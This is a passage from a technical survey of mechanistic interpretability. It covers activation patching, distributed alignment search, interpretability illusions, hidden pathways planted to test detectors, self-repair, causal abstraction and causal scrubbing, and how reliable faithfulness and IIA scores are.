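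MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers, and its second matrix $W$ turns them into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three-quarters of the hidden space, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

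The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They searched for one direction that carries the position signal in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then tested both on sentences with new names, objects and wording. The middle column below shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

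| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction, only the part the name movers read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

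The direction in the MLP behaves like the one in the toy network. Patching along it removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthens that preference. Removing the part of the direction that $W$ ignores also eliminates most of the effect, although that part can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect in the corresponding test. It also closely matches the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

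In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They still found a direction in the MLP that changed the answer, and its effect was even stronger, so a search can evidently succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

They found the same pattern in factual recall. Patching along a trained direction made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

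This also helps explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. A rank-one edit and a patch along one direction $v$ both add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by a number that depends on the input. For the patch, that vector is $Wv$. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by creating a new route through a layer that never stored the fact.

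### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common. If two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them also receives the signal. Its hidden activations then probably contain a disconnected direction that varies with the signal. They almost certainly also contain a direction that can produce the signal, because $W$ can write in any direction of the residual stream. Combining the two directions gives a patch that appears to work. But this argument is based on how transformers are built, and the direct evidence covers two tasks.

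The toy network also shows why "illusion" is a contestable word. We can write its output as

$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3$$

On ordinary inputs, each of the three terms is the same size as $x$, and the first two cancel. On this description, the direction (1, 1, 0) does carry the signal, but a second direction normally cancels its effect. Patching only the first direction stops the two effects from cancelling. Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour equally well.

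Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network but think it unlikely for real ones, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, including layers with random weights. They also consider it reasonable to treat heads and MLP layers as separate units, since the two tend to perform different functions.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject Makelov and colleagues' central claim. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject good explanations too. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the original paper with advancing the field.

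The objection to the definition is reasonable, since a change of coordinates can turn an illusory direction into a meaningful one. But in the experiment with random weights, the search found a direction that controls the answer in a layer that could not have learned the task. Whether or not that direction counts as illusory, this result is a reason not to treat a successful search as sufficient evidence.

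It may be more useful to ask whether the patched model is in a state that it also reaches without patching. In the toy network, $h_2$ is always 0 on real inputs but 2 after the patch. The patch therefore shows how the network responds to an off-distribution activation, one that real inputs never produce.

### How far interventions push a model from its normal states

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions produce such activations. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

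When patching combines parts of different natural activations, it is hard to avoid creating an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched point is (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always contain the patched point.

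To measure divergence in real models, they collected natural activations that already had the property each intervention was supposed to create. They compared these with the intervened activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. They tested three methods in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

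Some divergence from normal activations is harmless, so this doesn't invalidate the methods. If an activation moves in a direction that later computation ignores, the model's behavior doesn't change. If later computation uses only the sign of a number, an unusual size makes no difference as long as the sign is right.

They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They show this with a small network that has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the units' total activation is above zero. Each class contains two natural activations. We turn a class B activation into a class A one by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

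| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the added vector represents the difference between A and B as the network computes it.

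Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation back to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence produced it. But the test also removes the effect in the second case, where the only active unit is one that class A normally uses. The midpoint between the two natural A activations scores 0. So an effect's disappearance under this test does not show that a hidden pathway was responsible.

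A patch that activates a hidden pathway can also look successful in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. After the patch on the first B case, a context signal of 0.8 makes the network choose C, though that signal would be too weak to do so in an ordinary run. With a signal below 0.75, the same patch looks successful. Ruling out such failures would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

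To reduce divergence, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each intervention they average natural activations that have the intended properties, which gives a target $h_{\text{CL}}$ (CL stands for "counterfactual latent"). The penalty for an intervened activation $\hat h$ is

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The penalty is small when the two vectors are close together and point the same way. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of DAS.

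They also tested a version that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal. On an artificial task with ten classes, it lowered the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes left out of the training.

The penalty reduces divergence whether or not it is harmful, and it can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

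### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September preprint, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore built hidden pathways into four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the versions of Pythia with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

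Each added unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP layer along a direction $u$ and computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any of their test prompts, so the unit outputs 0 unless an intervention pushes the model beyond its normal range. They planted 24 such units at a time, then intervened on the residual stream at an earlier layer. If a patch gave the intended answer but the answer changed back when they switched the units off, they counted the patch as a wrong-mechanism success.

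They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total, including some on unmodified models. They scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range across models and tasks for three methods.

| Where the planted units send their output | Distance from natural activations | Clamping later neurons | Projecting, then clamping |
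|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the residual stream | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations, the obvious warning sign, was useless here for detecting patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, and it was often misleading. On the pronoun task, these successes lay closer to natural activations than genuine ones did in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. A low divergence score therefore doesn't guarantee that a patch worked through the right mechanism.

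Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. It runs the patched model again but keeps every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. The score is the part of the decision that disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\text{margin before clamping} - \text{margin after clamping}}{\text{typical margin on natural prompts}}$$

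The margin is the size of the logit difference between the two answers, and negative scores count as 0. If clamping reduces a margin from 4 to 1 and the typical margin is 3, the score is 1.

HPC works well when the pathway pushes individual neurons out of range, but that is close to what it was designed to detect. Clamping units that write directly to the residual stream is almost the same as switching them off, which is also how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. The fourth kind of pathway is a fairer test because only the combination of neuron values is unusual. In the three larger models, simple clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on this test. Projecting later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping helped in most cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score was 0.48.

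DAS often found the planted pathways without being directed to them. On the pronoun task, when individual neurons left their natural range, more than half of the margin came from the pathways in 81 to 100% of its successes. On verb agreement, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but 17 to 76% in the larger models. DAS training selects whatever direction changes the answer most easily, whether or not it is part of the model's usual mechanism.

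When Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers, the share of DAS's successes on the pronoun task that depended on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. Its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

### What this says about ordinary models

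Because Liu and Chen planted these pathways themselves, they could use them to test whether a detector finds pathways that are present, but not to measure how often training produces them. To measure that, they applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1, which means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical margin.

For standard patching and ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% in every model and task. In a restricted search, DAS could not use its own best direction or the directions along which activations vary most. With only one of these high-variance directions excluded, the search still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes scored above 1. This suggests that the model's genuine signal extends over more directions than the search excluded.

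Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. In the same restricted search, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement (about 30%) and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task depended on out-of-range activity. All of them occurred at the last token and involved normally active neurons operating outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody can switch off a natural pathway to check.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that HPC can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

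The low rates also do not settle the dispute between Makelov et al. and Wu et al. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov et al. had already said the illusion is less likely. Makelov et al. had found the illusion in the hidden activations of MLP layers, which Liu and Chen did not patch.

The numbers for individual experiments are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. They therefore report only averages over many experiments.

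### When an important component shows no effect

Interventions can also miss a component that the model uses. If later components compensate for its removal, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, the output hardly changes. This effect is called self-repair, and it makes the component look unimportant in an ablation.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair at the level of whole layers. When they removed an attention layer from a language model recalling facts, another layer often compensated. This happened even though they had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the redundancy. Makelov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that patching whole components can produce false negatives.

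Comparing a head's direct and total effects can reveal self-repair. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit difference, and the total effect is how far the logit difference falls when we remove the head. If a hypothetical head directly adds 2 but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, changes in the rest of the network have restored 1.5. Ablation alone would make this head look a quarter as important as it is in the ordinary run.

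In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, and tested the models on general text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair occurred throughout, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the model overcompensated. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor.

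Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation and requires no backup component. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a transformer computes its logits. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit difference and everything else contributes 4. If removing the head makes the residual stream 10% smaller, normalisation enlarges what is left, and the other contributions become 4/0.9, or about 4.4. The logit difference then falls by 1.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling accounts for part of the self-repair they observed, and that small groups of MLP neurons account for another part.

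Self-repair also complicates the search for hidden pathways. Liu and Chen warn that clamping later neurons can trigger compensation, so HPC may give a wrong estimate of how much a decision depends on those neurons. This matters most for the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen can't check the score against a known pathway.

### When components act together

A patch can also give a misleading estimate when it activates no hidden pathway and triggers no repair. One component's effect often depends on another's state, so patching the first also measures their interaction. According to Liu and Chen, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that patching estimates include these interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

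Suppose two components have activations $a$ and $b$, and the score is $a + b + ab$. Both activations are 0 in the corrupted run, and they equal each other in the clean run. We can restore $a$ in the corrupted run (denoising) or remove it from the clean run (noising).

| Clean value of $a$ and $b$ | Clean score | Effect of restoring $a$ | Effect of removing $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 (67%) |
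| 3 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) |

The two components play identical roles, but $a$ appears to account for anywhere from 20 to 80% of the score. Restoring $a$ leaves out the product $ab$, while removing $a$ counts the whole product. The gap widens as the two runs differ more, because the product grows faster than the separate terms. $a$ has no single correct share, because part of the score depends on both components together.

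Such interactions may be one reason why the separate effects of GPT-2 small's neurons added up to far less than their joint effect in Vig and colleagues' study.

### Which checks to run

The right check depends on the mistake that is most likely in a given experiment.

| Possible mistake | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The patch combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one | A direction has a strong effect, but patching the whole component does not | Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, or search in the residual stream |
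| An off-distribution activation opens a hidden pathway | Often none in the output or in the distance from natural activations | Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges, and repeat the patch in other contexts |
| Later components compensate for an ablation | A component writes strongly towards the answer, but removing it changes little | Compare direct and total effects, and remove suspected backups at the same time |
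| Components interact | Single effects do not add up, or noising and denoising disagree | Patch components together, in both directions, using prompts that differ as little as possible |

The first check needs only the model's weights and a few extra runs. The second is less dependable, because no test that Liu and Chen tried reliably detects a pathway whose neurons all stay within their normal ranges. The last two take a lot of compute in large models, which have too many possible combinations of components to test them all.

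How much checking is needed also depends on the claim. To show only that a direction can control the output, it is enough that the patch works across the relevant inputs, even if it puts the model into an unusual state. To show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes, researchers also need evidence about its ordinary states.

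## When do interventions confirm an explanation of how a model works?

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters for a behaviour, but an explanation of how a model works also has to include the quantities the model computes on the way to its answer and the order in which it combines them. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object task does this, since it amounts to an algorithm. To confirm it, a researcher has to show that interventions on the model have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm.

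Causal abstraction is the theory of when interventions confirm an explanation of how a model works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes both the network and the algorithm proposed to explain it as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always lead to the same result.

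### Swapping a hypothesised variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons carries S. To test this, we take a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).

1. On the base input, the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the source input, it computes S = 9 and outputs 15.
3. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set S to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
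4. We then run the network on the base input, but give the group of neurons the values they had on the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

This is an interchange intervention. In the network it is activation patching, but we can use the algorithm to predict a specific answer, which in this case neither ordinary run gives.

A single successful swap is still weak evidence. The table shows what the network would output if the neurons carried something else.

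| What the neurons carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers run it on (1, 2, 3) after replacing one internal activation with its value from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 6). An output of 12 would fit three hypotheses: the activation could encode the sum of the first two numbers, the last two, or the first and third. The source (4, 7, 9) tells them apart, because they then predict 14, 17 and 15 respectively. Researchers therefore need many swaps, including some on which rival explanations disagree.

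The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When the base and the source have the same value of S, the algorithm predicts no change, so swapping neurons that do nothing would also count as agreement. If the task has only two answers, a wrong hypothesis will still predict many swaps correctly by chance. An IIA of 60% can therefore be close to chance on one task and impressive on another.

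Geiger and colleagues study a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They set a network's weights by hand so that four neurons would represent the first comparison and four others the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping a single comparison, and 531,441 for swapping both comparisons from two different sources. The network and the algorithm agreed every time. A language model has too many possible swaps to test them all, so researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a sample.

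### How distributed alignment search finds the variable

A trained network rarely keeps a variable in its own group of neurons. Suppose our adding network has two neurons, with activations

$$n_1 = 0.6S - 0.8c \qquad n_2 = 0.8S + 0.6c$$

and outputs $-0.2n_1 + 1.4n_2$, which equals S + c. Both neurons mix S with c, so patching either one from the source (4, 5, 6) gives the wrong answer.

| What we patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
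|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.76 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.6 | 10.8 | 15.24 |
| Both neurons | 0.6 | 10.8 | 15 |
| The direction (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The direction (0.6, 0.8) carries S, and patching along it gives 12. DAS finds such directions by training. It uses a rotation matrix $R$ to describe the activation $h$ in new coordinates, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source run and the rest from the base run, and rotates the result back:

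$$h_{\text{patched}} = R^\top \begin{pmatrix} (R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1 \ldots k} \\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1 \ldots d} \end{pmatrix}$$

The researcher first chooses the layer, the token position and $k$. Training then adjusts $R$ so that the patched network gives the answers the algorithm predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on pairs of inputs that training did not use.

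When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task with the shapes instead of writing its weights by hand, they couldn't tell from the weights how it worked, but DAS found a rotation under which the network behaved like the algorithm. However, DAS trains $R$ to produce the predicted answers, and as the previous section showed, such a search can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

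### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test the variables in a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests whether anything the hypothesis leaves out matters. It replaces activations throughout the network with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. Researchers usually score the hypothesis by how much of the model's performance remains.

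Our hypothesis predicts that the output for (1, 2, 3) will still be 6 if the neurons for S take their values from (3, 0, 8), where a + b is also 3, and the neurons for c take theirs from (7, 5, 3), where c is also 3. All the other neurons can take their values from any input, such as (5, 9, 1). But if the supposed S neurons carry only a, and b reaches the output by a route we had dismissed as irrelevant, the network will add 3, 9 and 3 and output 15, and we would reject the hypothesis. Patching only the supposed S neurons would have left that other route undisturbed.

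Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a hypothesis that is too detailed. If we claimed that the network stores a and b separately, the test would only swap activations between inputs that agree on both. Such inputs also agree on a + b, so the claim would pass even if the network stored only the sum. Swapping a on its own would expose the mistake, because no part of the network corresponds to a alone. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every activation depends on every detail of the input would always pass, because it leaves no activations to replace, even though it doesn't explain how the network works.

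The score can also miss errors that cancel out. An average logit difference, for example, may stay the same when replacements raise the difference on some prompts and lower it on others.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

The rotation in DAS is one example of an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates so that some of them can stand for the algorithm's variables. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given some assumptions:

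- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- every output can result from some activation in each layer
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different activation, then an activation identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recode the activation as whatever values the algorithm would compute for that input, even if the network never computes them. And if every output has some activation that produces it, the map can turn each swapped state into one that produces the predicted answer, so the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

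Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. On the task with two pairs, linear maps worked well in the early layers of a small network and much worse in the third, which suggested that the comparisons took place early. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned the task, yet nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, the most complex map had almost perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000.

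Even with nonlinear maps, IIA stayed around 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object before comparing anything. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed in practice.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, their interchange intervention accuracy rose roughly as the model's ability did and came close to perfect only after full training. We would expect this from a test that detects the model's mechanism. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that linear maps too can learn part of the task.

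The restriction to linear maps is also more reasonable if models represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This supports linear maps as a working assumption, but the evidence is limited because most researchers have searched with linear tools.

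Held-out data can also reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but only if the data differ from those examples in the right way. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. The same kind of map had passed on new sentences when the training and test sentences could share names.

### Linear maps can also connect unrelated directions

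Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that interventions using linear maps can also appear to confirm a false explanation. They invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". They then trained a linear map to find the rule in Pythia-1B. Swapping in the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman made plural verbs more likely, as the rule predicts.

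The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The map connected the two, so a difference in gender moved the activation along the direction for number. *Parasite Features* calls such a combination a parasite feature.

The maps were only slightly more flexible than those of ordinary DAS. They could rotate the activation and then apply any invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, which allows stretching and shearing. Pure rotations did not reliably find the rule, but the paper proves that they too can find parasite features under stricter conditions.

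Nobody would believe the rule about gender, so that case is harmless, but the same problem arose with a plausible hypothesis about how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that the model adds the ones, carries 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and then adds the tens, as people learn to do at school. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91, while for 18 + 11 there is no carry. If the hypothesis is right, copying the carry from the second problem into the first should change 91 to 81.

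The researchers couldn't find a carry variable with rotations, but they did with the more flexible maps, and swapping its value often gave the predicted answer. They then removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found this way. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%. So the subspace can control the answer, but addition hardly depends on it. The researchers could also train maps that used the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes it even less likely that the original map captured part of the model's method.

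The paper acknowledges that self-repair might hide the effect of removing the subspace. Even so, removing it is an easy check that a high IIA doesn't replace. This check couldn't be used for the rule about gender, because the model doesn't follow that rule and so has no performance to lose.

A parasite feature can be harder to detect than the subspace illusion in the previous section. Both of its directions may be active on ordinary inputs, and the patched activation may resemble one the model naturally produces on another input. A check for dormant directions or unusual activations could therefore miss it.

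### Many explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation may pass the same test, even when the kind of map is fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that passed in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". An explanation has to identify which method the network uses and where each step happens.

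Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers normally use to explain how a model works. In one, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts do. To test this strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

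In the other strategy, which DAS uses, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms passed, so a researcher could not tell from perfect accuracy on swaps which one the network runs.

The numbers grew quickly when they repeated the experiment with larger hidden layers.

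| | Layers of 2 neurons (median) | Layers of 5 neurons (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Ways to match an algorithm to the network | 8 | 3,700 |

Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

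These networks are very different from language models. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation, whereas a language task offers thousands of different prompts. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem may not occur in large models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears with scale should show why.

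They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets us control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. This is a good answer as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. But explanations that have matched on every test so far can still predict different behavior on a new kind of input, and then it matters which one is right.

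### Scores depend on how the researcher runs the test

Measuring a circuit's faithfulness raises a similar problem. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported that faithfulness scores are sensitive to details of the ablation, such as which values replace the rest of the model and whether the researcher removes whole components or single connections. They argued that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. For instance, the indirect-object circuit's 87% score comes from a test that sets the other heads to their averages on similar sentences, so the circuit doesn't have to work out that the sentence contains names or that the answer should be one of them.

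*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much the choice of interventions can matter. Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 in several ways and checked whether each smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. Each swap replaced the activations of randomly selected units with those from another image. The table shows how often each smaller network agreed with the original.

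| How he reduced the layer | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 (%) | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units into others | 98.4 | 55.9 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0 | 68.9 |
| Keeping random units | 95.4 | 52.1 |

The same simplified network scores almost perfectly on faithfulness under mild swaps and poorly under severe ones. In one comparison under severe swaps, the score was 67% by one measure of agreement and 58% by another. Under mild swaps, the measures agreed to within statistical uncertainty. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher also states which interventions and which measure produced it.

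A shared benchmark at least ensures that everyone runs the same test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and others released in 2025, separately compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables. Methods based on attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. DAS was best at finding variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

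The result for DAS calls for some caution because DAS trains directly on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Researchers had also proposed the carry variable in this benchmark as a plausible part of how models add. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, and the *Parasite Features* result shows that a more flexible map, the obvious next step, can raise the score without finding anything the model uses. A method that moves up such a ranking has become better at controlling the output, but may not have become better at finding mechanisms.

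### How certain is the score itself?

Researchers usually report an IIA or a recovery score as a single number, calculated from a few thousand swaps at most. Asiaee proposes adding statistical guarantees. Suppose each intervention receives a score between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of interventions, fixed in advance. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that with probability of at least $1 - \delta$ the true average is within

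$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. An IIA of 94% could then be as low as 89.7%, and two methods that differ by 3 points may not differ at all.

This formula doesn't account for researchers who check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Asiaee handles this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. The simplest version widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points. A more efficient version takes advantage of scores that often vary little, and in his experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions to certify the same claim.

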